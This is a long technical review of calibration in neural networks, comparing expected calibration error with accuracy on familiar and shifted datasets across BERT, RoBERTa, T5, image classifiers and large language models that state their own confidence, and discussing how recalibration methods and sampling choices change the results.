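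These comparisons are between different networks on the same data, so they don't show what happens when one network is tested on harder data. But the explanation suggests that if a network learns its confidence from examples it classifies almost perfectly, it should be overconfident on data where it is less accurate, and more so the lower its accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found a similar process in transformers. As T5 and RoBERTa trained for longer, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising in both right and wrong answers. ECE therefore rose even though the dataset's difficulty had not changed.

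A later study, *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), did not find a general trade-off between accuracy and calibration. It evaluated 117,702 convolutional networks and 11 vision transformers on three sets of small images. Among networks with an accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but this pattern did not hold across the full range of accuracy. A network's calibration ranking on CIFAR-10 was also only weakly related to its ranking on CIFAR-100, so a test on one dataset does not reliably show which architecture will be well calibrated on another.

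### BERT and RoBERTa on three pairs of datasets

Desai and Durrett tested fine-tuned transformers on three language tasks, each with a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset. For natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they trained the models on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions. The unfamiliar dataset was MNLI, which covers many genres. For paraphrase detection, they trained the models on pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP) and then tested them on pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB). For commonsense reasoning, they trained the models to choose the best of four continuations of a sentence in SWAG and then tested them on HellaSWAG, its adversarial successor.

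Two older models without such pretraining, DA and ESIM, served as a comparison. All figures are percentages, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

| Familiar / unfamiliar dataset | Model | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI / MNLI | DA | 84.63 | 1.02 | 57.12 | 8.79 |
| | ESIM | 88.32 | 1.33 | 60.91 | 12.78 |
| | BERT | 90.04 | 2.54 | 73.52 | 7.03 |
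| | RoBERTa | 91.23 | 1.93 | 78.79 | 3.62 |
| QQP / TwitterPPDB | DA | 85.85 | 3.37 | 83.36 | 9.79 |
| | ESIM | 87.75 | 3.65 | 84.00 | 8.38 |
| | BERT | 90.27 | 2.71 | 87.63 | 8.51 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.11 | 2.33 | 86.72 | 9.55 |
| SWAG / HellaSWAG | DA | 46.80 | 5.98 | 32.48 | 40.37 |
| | ESIM | 52.09 | 7.01 | 32.08 | 19.57 |
| | BERT | 79.40 | 2.49 | 34.48 | 12.62 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.45 | 1.76 | 41.68 | 11.93 |

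In all twelve rows, accuracy is lower and ECE is higher on the unfamiliar dataset. The direction of these changes, taken alone, supports the hypothesis.

On familiar datasets, however, a pretrained transformer can be nine or ten points less accurate on one task than on another without being worse calibrated. RoBERTa's accuracy was 82% on SWAG and 91% on SNLI, but its ECE was 1.76 on SWAG and 1.93 on SNLI. BERT's accuracy was almost 11 points lower on SWAG, and its ECE was also about the same. RoBERTa's mean confidence on SWAG must have been within two points of its accuracy, because a model that was always certain would have had an ECE of 17.6. Its low ECE there therefore can't be explained by what Chen and colleagues suspect, which is that in-distribution ECE is low only because models are nearly always right and nearly always confident. DA and ESIM did have a higher ECE on SWAG than on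 SNLI, but they were right only about half the time on SWAG. Three datasets are too few to establish a general rule about accuracy and calibration.

Calibration error doesn't track accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets either. From QQP to TwitterPPDB, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 4 points and its ECE roughly quadrupled. From SNLI to MNLI, its accuracy fell by 12 points, but its ECE only about doubled. Its mean confidence may even have been higher on TwitterPPDB than on QQP. If all of the calibration error on TwitterPPDB was overconfidence, mean confidence there was $86.7 + 9.6$, or about 96%, while on QQP it was at most $91.1 + 2.3$, or about 93%.

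On HellaSWAG, by contrast, RoBERTa's mean confidence was at least 27 points lower than on SWAG, while its accuracy was 41 points lower. This bound follows from the ECE scores. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence was at least 81% on SWAG and at most 54% on HellaSWAG. The drop in confidence was too small to keep the model calibrated, but it was proportionally much larger than T5's on ANLI, where confidence fell only a sixth as much as accuracy.

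Accuracy alone also does little to determine ECE on HellaSWAG. DA, ESIM and BERT all had accuracies between 32% and 35%, but their ECEs were 40, 20 and 13, respectively.

Desai and Durrett also searched for the best temperature for each dataset. For RoBERTa it was between 1.1 and 1.4 on the three familiar datasets and on MNLI, but 2.79 on TwitterPPDB and 2.77 on HellaSWAG. RoBERTa's accuracy was 87% on TwitterPPDB and 42% on HellaSWAG, so the best temperature clearly doesn't follow accuracy. They suggest that it depends on how much the data differs from the training data. This is only a guess, because they tested three unfamiliar datasets and had no separate measure of that difference.

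### What label smoothing changes

Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the true class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers that target. Desai and Durrett set it to 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. The effect on ECE was as follows:

| Model | Familiar / unfamiliar dataset | Ordinary training, familiar | Ordinary training, unfamiliar | Label smoothing, familiar | Label smoothing, unfamiliar |
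|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI / MNLI | 2.54 | 7.03 | 7.12 | 3.74 |
| | QQP / TwitterPPDB | 2.71 | 8.51 | 6.33 | 6.30 |
| | SWAG / HellaSWAG | 2.49 | 12.62 | 10.01 | 5.73 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI / MNLI | 1.93 | 3.62 | 6.38 | 4.50 |
| | QQP / TwitterPPDB | 2.33 | 9.55 | 6.11 | 8.91 |
| | SWAG / HellaSWAG | 1.76 | 11.93 | 8.81 | 2.14 |

Smoothing lowered RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14, close to what ordinary training achieves on familiar data, but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. The smoothed model is therefore better calibrated on the harder dataset, which reverses the usual pattern. This reversal occurs in four of the six rows. In BERT's paraphrase row the two values differ by at most 0.03, and only RoBERTa on tweets still has a clearly higher ECE on unfamiliar data.

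Label smoothing can leave a model better calibrated on harder data, probably because it lowers confidence everywhere and so makes the model underconfident on data it handles well. Chen and colleagues trained T5 with label smoothing to classify the sentiment of Amazon food reviews. On those reviews, the model was right 91% of the time with a mean confidence of 86%. On SST-5, a set of movie reviews, its accuracy was 71% and its mean confidence 74%. As the model went from underconfident to slightly overconfident, its ECE fell from 6.8 to 5.6 despite the lower accuracy.

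Smoothing changed T5's accuracy by less than two points on every dataset that Chen and colleagues tried. So on some hard datasets, a training choice can remove most of the calibration error while the model still makes about as many mistakes, which means low accuracy is not sufficient for high ECE. But smoothing doesn't teach a model to recognize hard examples, and it doesn't always produce good calibration. The smoothed T5 still had an ECE of 16 on a set of tweets where its accuracy was 54%.

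### The nearly empty low-confidence bins

The low-confidence bins with zero accuracy in Desai and Durrett's reliability diagrams come from familiar data, on which the models seldom have low confidence. Some of these bins can't contain any answers, since the lower five of ten equal bins are always empty in a two-class task.

The low-confidence bins contain too few answers to measure the model's calibration reliably. If a perfectly calibrated model gives three answers with a confidence of 0.35, there is a 27% chance ($0.65^3$) that all three are wrong and the diagram shows an accuracy of zero for that bin.

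These diagrams therefore can't support the claim that calibration is worst at the lowest confidence. A harder dataset would be a better test, because more predictions fall in the low-confidence bins. RoBERTa's mean confidence on HellaSWAG was at most 54%, so many of its answers must have had low or middling confidence.

### How unfamiliar data can break calibration while accuracy holds

A model is calibrated only relative to a particular mix of examples. Moreo (2025) points out in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that a classifier is unlikely to stay well calibrated when that mix changes. Unlike the label shift discussed earlier, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, but leaves the probability of each true class given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$, the same.

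Covariate shift can worsen calibration without changing accuracy. As an illustration, a hypothetical model receives four types of input, A, B, C and D, and cannot distinguish A from B or C from D.

| Kind of example | Confidence | Accuracy | Share before the shift | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 25% | 0% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 25% | 50% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 25% | 50% |
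| D | 0.60 | 0.45 | 25% | 0% |

Before the shift, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time and those with 0.6 are right 60% of the time. Accuracy is 70% and ECE is zero. After the shift, the 0.8 group is right 65% of the time and the 0.6 group 75%. Accuracy is still 70%, but ECE is 15 points. The original calibration depended on errors in opposite directions cancelling out, and they no longer do so in the new mix of examples.

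Now suppose the model could tell the four kinds apart and gave them confidences of 0.95, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.45. No change in the mix could then create a calibration error. If every example were of kind D, accuracy would drop to 45% but ECE would remain zero. So covariate shift worsens calibration through differences between examples that the model's confidence fails to reflect, not through harder inputs alone. These differences can stay hidden as long as the test data resembles the training data.

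Real datasets often also differ in what their labels mean. In TwitterPPDB, two tweets count as paraphrases if they link to the same web address. A model trained on Quora's labels hasn't learned this definition, so its confidence could be perfectly calibrated under Quora's definition but still be wrong for TwitterPPDB. This may partly explain why TwitterPPDB hurt calibration so much and accuracy so little.

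A model can also learn cues that work only in its training data. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, fine-tuned five transformers on eight text classification tasks and counted how often the words that most influenced a prediction were closely tied to the predicted label. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, all five models had an ECE of about 1%, and at least 92% of their predictions relied on such words. The paper calls these words shortcuts and concludes that low ECE doesn't mean that a model's decision rules will generalize. Its definition is broad enough to count "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a cue that is right 99% of the time in the training domain justifies 99% confidence there, and the model will keep that confidence where the cue no longer works.

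### Separating difficulty from shift

Most unfamiliar datasets in these studies are also harder for the model, so the results don't show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty raises ECE. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by reversing the usual setup, training T5 on Dynasent, a sentiment dataset that people had helped to make difficult, and testing it on two easier ones. The table compares their results with those of three more conventional experiments. The last column divides the change in mean confidence by the change in accuracy, both measured relative to the training source. A value of 1 means that confidence and accuracy changed by the same amount.

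| Training source | Test data | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Change in confidence per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 86.5 | 94.9 | 8.4 | |
| | HANS | 55.1 | 92.4 | 37.3 | 0.08 |
| | ANLI | 31.3 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 0.17 |
| Amazon reviews | Amazon reviews | 91.0 | 95.7 | 4.9 | |
| | SST-5 | 69.7 | 82.8 | 13.5 | 0.61 |
| | SemEval | 55.0 | 76.8 | 21.8 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | Civil Comments | 86.1 | 94.2 | 7.7 | |
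| | Hate Speech | 75.5 | 92.5 | 17.2 | 0.16 |
| | Implicit Hate | 60.6 | 89.7 | 28.8 | 0.18 |
| Dynasent | Dynasent | 78.5 | 86.8 | 8.4 | |
| | Amazon reviews | 86.6 | 95.3 | 8.7 | 1.04 |
| | DSC | 90.0 | 94.4 | 4.5 | 0.66 |

An easier dataset can have a higher ECE when it is unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar data worsens calibration only when it is also harder, and they state that ECE decreased under hard-to-easy shift with every method they tried. In their results, ECE did fall on DSC, from 8.4 to 4.5, but it rose slightly on the Amazon reviews, even though accuracy was eight points higher there than on Dynasent. The gap was larger after temperature scaling, with an ECE of 1.0 on Dynasent and 3.4 on the Amazon reviews.

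Two T5 models, one trained on Amazon reviews and the other on Dynasent, were both tested on one set of Amazon reviews, so only their training differed. The Amazon-trained model had a confidence of 95.7%, an accuracy of 91.0% and an ECE of 4.9. The Dynasent-trained model, which was not trained on such reviews, was almost as confident, at 95.3%, but its accuracy was 86.6% and its ECE was 8.7. Unfamiliarity lowered accuracy by 4.4 points but barely changed confidence, so ECE rose by nearly as much, 3.8 points.

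Difficulty still matters a good deal in these data. Within each of the three conventional experiments, the dataset with the lowest accuracy has the highest ECE. But the size of the effect varies widely by task. T5 was right 55% of the time on both SemEval, a set of tweets, and HANS, but its ECE was 22 on SemEval and 37 on HANS. HANS consists of sentence pairs designed around invalid rules of thumb that models tend to learn, such as relying on shared words, and these misleading cues keep confidence up. On sentiment data, T5's confidence fell by more than half as much as its accuracy, compared with less than a fifth as much in the other two tasks.

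Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, happened to reverse the roles of Desai and Durrett's datasets, training on MNLI and using SNLI as the unfamiliar dataset. Calibration again worsened outside the training domain for all five kinds of transformer they fine-tuned. So a model's higher ECE on MNLI after training on SNLI can't simply be a property of MNLI. Switching datasets in either direction probably reduces accuracy, however, so these results can't separate unfamiliarity from low accuracy the way the hard-to-easy experiment does.

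Chen and colleagues also gave T5 inputs with no right answer. After training on SST-2, a two-class sentiment dataset, its mean confidence was 98% on that dataset, 93% on unrelated passages from novels and 84% on strings of random words. After training on Yahoo, a harder dataset with ten topics, the corresponding figures were 83%, 48% and 57%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the training data, but the number of classes may account for much of it, because confidence can't go below 50% with two classes or 10% with ten. Confidence on random words should be close to these minimums, but it was far higher after training on either dataset.

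### Larger models cope better with unfamiliar data

*On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Dan and Roth, 2021) compared models of different sizes on a wide range of tasks. Smaller models were about as well calibrated as larger ones on familiar data, and often better, but larger models tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in the base and large versions of their five models, except on commonsense reasoning, where the large versions were better calibrated on familiar data too. They also found that models with fewer errors on unfamiliar data had a lower ECE there.

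A very small model can be poorly calibrated even on the kind of data it was trained on. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, a four-layer BERT had an ECE of 16.5% on such data, compared with about 3% for versions with six or more layers.

The training process that Chen and colleagues describe may explain this. In their experiments, larger models were more confident. ECE fell where the extra size also brought a large gain in accuracy. It rose where accuracy had already levelled off, as on the Yahoo topics, because only confidence grew. Large accuracy gains are more common on hard, unfamiliar data, while accuracy has more often levelled off on familiar data. If this is right, larger models have lower ECE on unfamiliar data because they are right more often, not because they are better at judging unfamiliar examples.

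### Image classifiers

In the largest survey of this question for transformers, Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 image models from 16 families, including vision transformers (ViT) and the convolutional BiT, on 79 datasets. Most of the datasets derive from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ImageNet-C, applies blur, pixelation and other corruptions to the photographs at five levels of severity, which makes the task harder while keeping the same pictures and classes.

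Error rates and ECE both generally rose with the severity of image corruption. Calibration deteriorated more slowly for ViT and for MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, than for other families, both before and after temperature scaling. On clean images, larger models in most families were more accurate but had slightly higher ECE, while on heavily corrupted images they had lower ECE. Dan and Roth found the same reversal in text.

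On naturally different images, such as drawings of ImageNet objects, more accurate models were also better calibrated, and the correlation was strong. It is a correlation across models, though, and it wasn't there on clean images, so it can't show that low accuracy causes miscalibration. One of the survey's experiments points the other way. Giving BiT models up to about 300 times as many images in pretraining consistently raised their accuracy, but their ECE after temperature scaling stayed essentially unchanged. (ECE estimates carry an accuracy-dependent bias, which matters for differences as small as those on clean images.)

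Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major reason for the differences between families. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) supports their ranking with a different measure of calibration. It tested a ViT and a ResNet on ImageNet photographs brightened or darkened by up to 50%, and the ViT consistently had a lower calibration error. For both models, the error barely changed with brightness.

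*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image models (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with the newer ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, and two newer transformers, BEiT and EVA. On clean ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for ViT. The newer models were underconfident, unlike the networks that Guo and colleagues studied.

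Harder images improved the newer models' calibration. As image corruption increased, their accuracy fell and so did their expected calibration error (ECE), while the older models' ECE rose steadily. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set on which all the models made more mistakes, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. Even on ImageNet-A, where every model's accuracy dropped sharply, the newer models' ECE stayed roughly stable.

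In both generations of models, confidence fell less than accuracy. This widens the gap between the two in an overconfident model. In an underconfident model, calibration improves until accuracy falls to the level of confidence. Hekler and colleagues found that newer models also moved less towards overconfidence than older ones, so their starting point doesn't fully explain the difference. Still, whether harder data appears to harm calibration depends largely on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on familiar data, and the hypothesis as usually stated assumes overconfidence.

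Pretraining also seems to help under more realistic shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks, with shifts such as new wildlife camera locations and new medical scanners. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

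### Recalibrating with data of the wrong difficulty

Temperature scaling fits its correction on a calibration set, and Guo and colleagues assumed that this set and the test data come from the same distribution. When they don't, the correction can be too weak or go in the wrong direction. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* traces the failure to a difference in difficulty (the ratio of wrong answers to right ones) between the two sets.

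Take a model that gives every answer the same confidence. The temperature that minimizes the loss on the calibration set makes this confidence equal to the accuracy there, $a_c$. If accuracy on the test data is $a_t$, then

$$\text{ECE after recalibration} = |a_c - a_t|.$$

The recalibrated model is well calibrated only if the two sets are equally hard for it. In practice, the model's confidence varies between answers, which weakens the effect, but a calibration set with many errors still leads to lower confidence than one with few.

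To test this without changing the subject matter, the researchers used a ResNet-152 and only ordinary ImageNet photographs. The original calibration set had a difficulty of 0.27, equivalent to an accuracy of about 79%. They made easier and harder versions by changing the proportion of images the model classified correctly, then measured ECE on a normal test set. Temperature scaling and a second, more flexible method both worked well when the calibration set was about as difficult as the original, but did worse as its difficulty moved away from that level.

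This shows that a difference in accuracy alone can spoil a recalibration, even on familiar data. Harder images might not have the same effect, though, because the researchers chose examples by whether the model had got them right, which necessarily changes the accuracy at each level of confidence. Images that are harder for a visible reason, such as blur, might lower the model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and a correction fitted on clear images could then hold up better.

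Desai and Durrett's results are consistent with a mismatch in the best temperature between datasets. RoBERTa's best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so a temperature fitted on SWAG reduced ECE on HellaSWAG only from 11.93 to 11.22. BERT was very slightly underconfident on SWAG, with a best temperature of 0.99, so recalibration raised its confidence a little and increased its ECE on HellaSWAG from 12.62 to 12.83. RoBERTa's best temperatures on SNLI and MNLI were closer, at 1.16 and 1.25, and the temperature fitted on SNLI reduced ECE on MNLI from 3.62 to 1.46.

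The damage can be greater for underconfident models. Temperature scaling on clean photographs raises their confidence, which can worsen their calibration on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues report that, at the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points and more elaborate methods also left it worse calibrated than no correction.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) also found poor calibration when it tested two fine-tuned emotion classifiers on text from outside their training domains. Even after scaling with temperatures fitted on familiar data, which averaged 2.1, the classifiers had expected calibration errors of 12.0% and 10.1%.

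One remedy is to estimate how hard the new data is. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble* fits one correction on the ordinary calibration set and another on a version with ten wrong answers for every right one, then blends the two. The weight on the ordinary correction is

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{mean confidence on the test data}}{\text{mean confidence on the calibration data}}.$$

This method needs no labels for the test data, and it generally improved calibration on unfamiliar images without harming it on familiar ones. But it works only if confidence falls when the data gets harder. For T5, mean confidence was 94.9% on MNLI and 92.4% on HANS, so the weight would be 0.97, and the method would treat HANS as almost as easy as MNLI, although accuracy was 31 points lower on HANS.

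Roschewitz and colleagues found a simpler remedy. They added a small number of irrelevant images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration set. For single models, this was the most effective way to improve calibration under shift, whichever recalibration method they used. But it often worsened calibration on familiar data, much as label smoothing did for BERT and RoBERTa.

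## Do large language models have higher calibration error on benchmarks where they are less accurate?

Usually they do, when confidence is measured by a number the model includes in its output. Most instruction-tuned and reasoning models output confidences of 80 to 100% on both easy and hard benchmarks, so ECE rises almost point for point as accuracy falls. With other measures of confidence, the relationship can be weaker, and in a few comparisons it is reversed.

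If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy $a$. Its ECE is therefore higher on the harder benchmark if mean confidence falls by less than accuracy does, and lower if mean confidence falls by more.

### Four reasoning models on five benchmarks

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, which all write out intermediate steps before answering. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks, namely ARC-Challenge (grade-school science), five subjects from MMLU (exam questions from many fields), StrategyQA (questions with unstated reasoning steps) and GPQA. They also used SimpleQA, which consists of short factual questions without answer options. They prompted each model in four ways, requesting a plain answer, step-by-step analysis, a confidence for every step, or five best guesses.

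All four models scored above 90% on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, about 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA and GPQA, and below 40% on SimpleQA. Their calibration was much worse on the last three benchmarks. Mei and colleagues averaged the results over the prompts and found that the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. The correlation was also strongly negative for each prompt separately.

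They attribute this to the models' stated confidence, which stayed high. On the three harder benchmarks, it was mostly between 85% and 100%, especially for Gemini and o3-mini. Claude had smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy and the lowest ECE on most of the benchmarks, although on average it was only about 2% more accurate than DeepSeek. Its better calibration must therefore come mostly from the confidence it states.

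Mei and colleagues also varied how long Claude and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more. The models got some questions wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals mean confidence, which rose with more reasoning by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

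In another experiment, which excluded Gemini, a fresh copy of each model read the original reasoning and gave a new confidence rating for the answer. The copy could not change the answer, so accuracy stayed the same. Asking the copy to look for flaws lowered ECE on SimpleQA for DeepSeek and o3-mini but raised it for Claude, which became more confident. Much of the error on a hard benchmark therefore depends on how the researcher asks for confidence.

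### Would a calibrated model show no correlation?

Claude may well be better calibrated, but its weaker correlation between accuracy and ECE is poor evidence for that. Mei and colleagues treat the weaker correlation as a sign of better calibration, and write that a well-calibrated model should have a correlation near zero.

Each correlation is calculated from only five benchmark averages. For Claude's correlation of −0.69, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.98 to 0.49. DeepSeek's correlation was about −0.96, but with so few points it is not clearly different from Claude's. SimpleQA also has a very large influence on the correlations. If a model scored 95, 92, 80 and 75% on the other benchmarks and 35% on SimpleQA, SimpleQA alone would account for about 70% of the variation in accuracy. It is also the only benchmark without answer options, so format and accuracy change together.

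A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line, however steep the line is. At accuracy $a$, a model that is always certain has an ECE of $1-a$, and a model whose overconfidence is always a tenth of its error rate has an ECE of $0.1(1-a)$. At 35% accuracy, these are 65 points and 6.5 points, but the correlation between accuracy and ECE is exactly −1 for both models.

A correlation of zero between accuracy and ECE doesn't imply good calibration either. In the earlier table, the hypothetical model whose confidence was always 0.5 had no such correlation, but its ECE averaged 24 points.

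Even a perfectly calibrated model can produce a correlation between accuracy and measured ECE. Its true ECE is zero on every benchmark, so any measured ECE comes from the chance variation described earlier, which depends on accuracy. If all answers within each benchmark had the same confidence, the expected ECEs on five equally large benchmarks with the accuracies above would all be small but would have a correlation of −0.83 with accuracy.

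The slope of confidence against accuracy, calculated earlier for T5, is more informative. Confidence can still differ from accuracy by a constant amount when the slope is 1, so mean overconfidence is also needed.

### Small models whose confidence barely moves

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate that slope. Shen tested eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA, where the wrong options reflect common misconceptions, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

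The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA used in this study originally listed the correct answer first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Without the shuffling, a small model that tended to choose the first option would have looked more accurate and better calibrated than it was.

Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both benchmarks. Shen attributes the larger models' lower ECE to their accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence. Across the 22 pairs of accuracy and ECE, the correlation is −0.98, and ECE falls by about 0.86 points for every point of accuracy gained. If the models were overconfident throughout, confidence rose by only about 0.14 points per point of accuracy.

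Comparing each model's results on the two benchmarks gives nearly the same answer. Average accuracy was 17.0 points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, and average ECE was 15.3 points higher. ECE was higher on TruthfulQA for nine of the eleven models. The other two were one-billion-parameter models whose accuracy differed by less than two points between the benchmarks.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also tested Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The sum of the model's accuracy and ECE equals its mean stated confidence if it is overconfident in every bin, and is an upper limit on that mean otherwise.

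| Benchmark | Source | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Implied mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Shen | 72.6 | 22.4 | 95.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Shen | 41.2 | 54.1 | 95.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* | 15.7 | 78.3 | 94.0 |

Accuracy fell by 57 points across the three benchmarks, while implied confidence fell by about one point. The two studies used different prompts, which makes the agreement more striking.

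Other recent tests found similar behaviour. Michael and colleagues report an average stated confidence of 88% across all their question sets. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models answering scientific questions mostly chose from a few high confidence scores. For instruction-tuned models, those scores did not correlate with accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most visibly OpenAI's gpt-oss models on difficult sets such as GPQA.

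Because confidence stays the same while accuracy changes, each benchmark needs a different correction. Shen fitted a temperature $T$ that turns a stated confidence $c$ into

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it was 3.24 on ARC-Challenge and 57.8 on TruthfulQA. The table shows how these temperatures change a stated confidence of 95%.

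| Model | Benchmark | Best temperature | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.97 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 8.94 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | ARC-Challenge | 3.24 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 57.8 | 51% |

Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence value from above 50% to below it. So if all of a model's confidence values exceed 50% and its accuracy $a$ is below 50%, its ECE will be at least $0.5 - a$ at any temperature. In eight of the 22 cases, the best temperature was at the limit of Shen's search, and the resulting ECE was close to this lower bound.

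Platt scaling removes the obstacle by adding a constant inside $\sigma$, which can shift every confidence value down. When fitted on 200 questions for each model and benchmark, it reduced average ECE from 34 points to 5.5 and weakened the correlation between accuracy and ECE from −0.98 to −0.35. Accuracy did not change, so the strong relationship in the raw results depended on uncorrected confidence.

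Platt scaling did not make the models' confidence better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, because it preserves the order of the confidence values. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 throughout. The largest Gemma model answered 89.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost no help in identifying the wrong answers.

### Why one study found the opposite

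Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that ECE rises with accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.760. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

Once a model has written its reasoning, it usually gives the final answer a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning is wrong. Their measure of confidence therefore includes earlier tokens as well as the answer. It uses the model's attention weights to find the earlier tokens that most influenced the answer, repeats this from those tokens back to the question, and then keeps at most ten that are similar to the answer. Confidence is the joint probability of the answer and these tokens, summed over a few likely alternatives to them.

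Before calculating ECE, Li and colleagues balanced each sample so that it had as many right answers as wrong ones. Accuracy in the sample was therefore always 50%, and the accuracy in their correlation has to be the model's original accuracy. Write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for mean confidence in right and wrong answers, as before. For a model that is overconfident in every bin,

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

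The original accuracy has dropped out of the formula, and only confidence remains. Two invented models show how this can reverse a ranking.

| | Accuracy (%) | Confidence when right (%) | Confidence when wrong (%) | ECE, all answers | ECE, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 90 | 97 | 87 | 6 | 42 |
| Weaker model | 40 | 85 | 75 | 39 | 30 |

The stronger model is much better calibrated across the full set of answers, but worse calibrated on the balanced sample, because there it is more confident without being more accurate.

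Perfectly calibrated models would also show the positive correlation, because balancing causes the same label shift as distribution alignment. If each model had an accuracy $a$ above 50% and gave every answer a confidence of $a$, its balanced ECE would be $a - 0.5$, and the correlation with accuracy would be exactly 1.

The measure of confidence adds to the effect because it multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens. For a ten-token answer, a model that gives each token a probability of 0.99 has a confidence of 0.90, while one that gives each token 0.93 has a confidence of 0.48. On a balanced sample, where half the answers are correct, the first model would be overconfident by 40 points and the second would be off by two. A model that is less sure of each token gets a low ECE without being any better at judging its answers.

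In an appendix, Li and colleagues discuss the same pattern across datasets and suggest that models may have overfitted to GSM8K. Nearly all their measures performed worse on GSM8K than on the harder sets, with confidence bunched near 1. Balancing right and wrong answers is a simpler explanation. At 90% accuracy, for example, balancing gives each wrong answer nine times the weight of a right one, so confidence that matched accuracy on the original questions looks far too high. The models may still have overfitted, but these ECE values can't establish that.

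The correlation of 0.760 is an average over the three datasets, so it also appears to compare models within each dataset. More accurate models tend to be more confident, as they would if they were well calibrated. This doesn't contradict Mei and colleagues, who kept every answer and compared each model's results across benchmarks.

### How the choice of confidence measure can reverse the sign

Even on the same balanced samples, different measures disagree about whether GSM8K or the harder MATH has the higher ECE. These are averages over the nine models, in points:

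| Confidence measure | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of the answer's tokens | 49.4 | 48.1 | 44.6 |
| Attention chain | 33.6 | 25.8 | 24.2 |
| Probability averaged over five sampled answers | 28.9 | 15.8 | 31.6 |
| Verbalized confidence | 42.9 | 45.1 | 39.7 |

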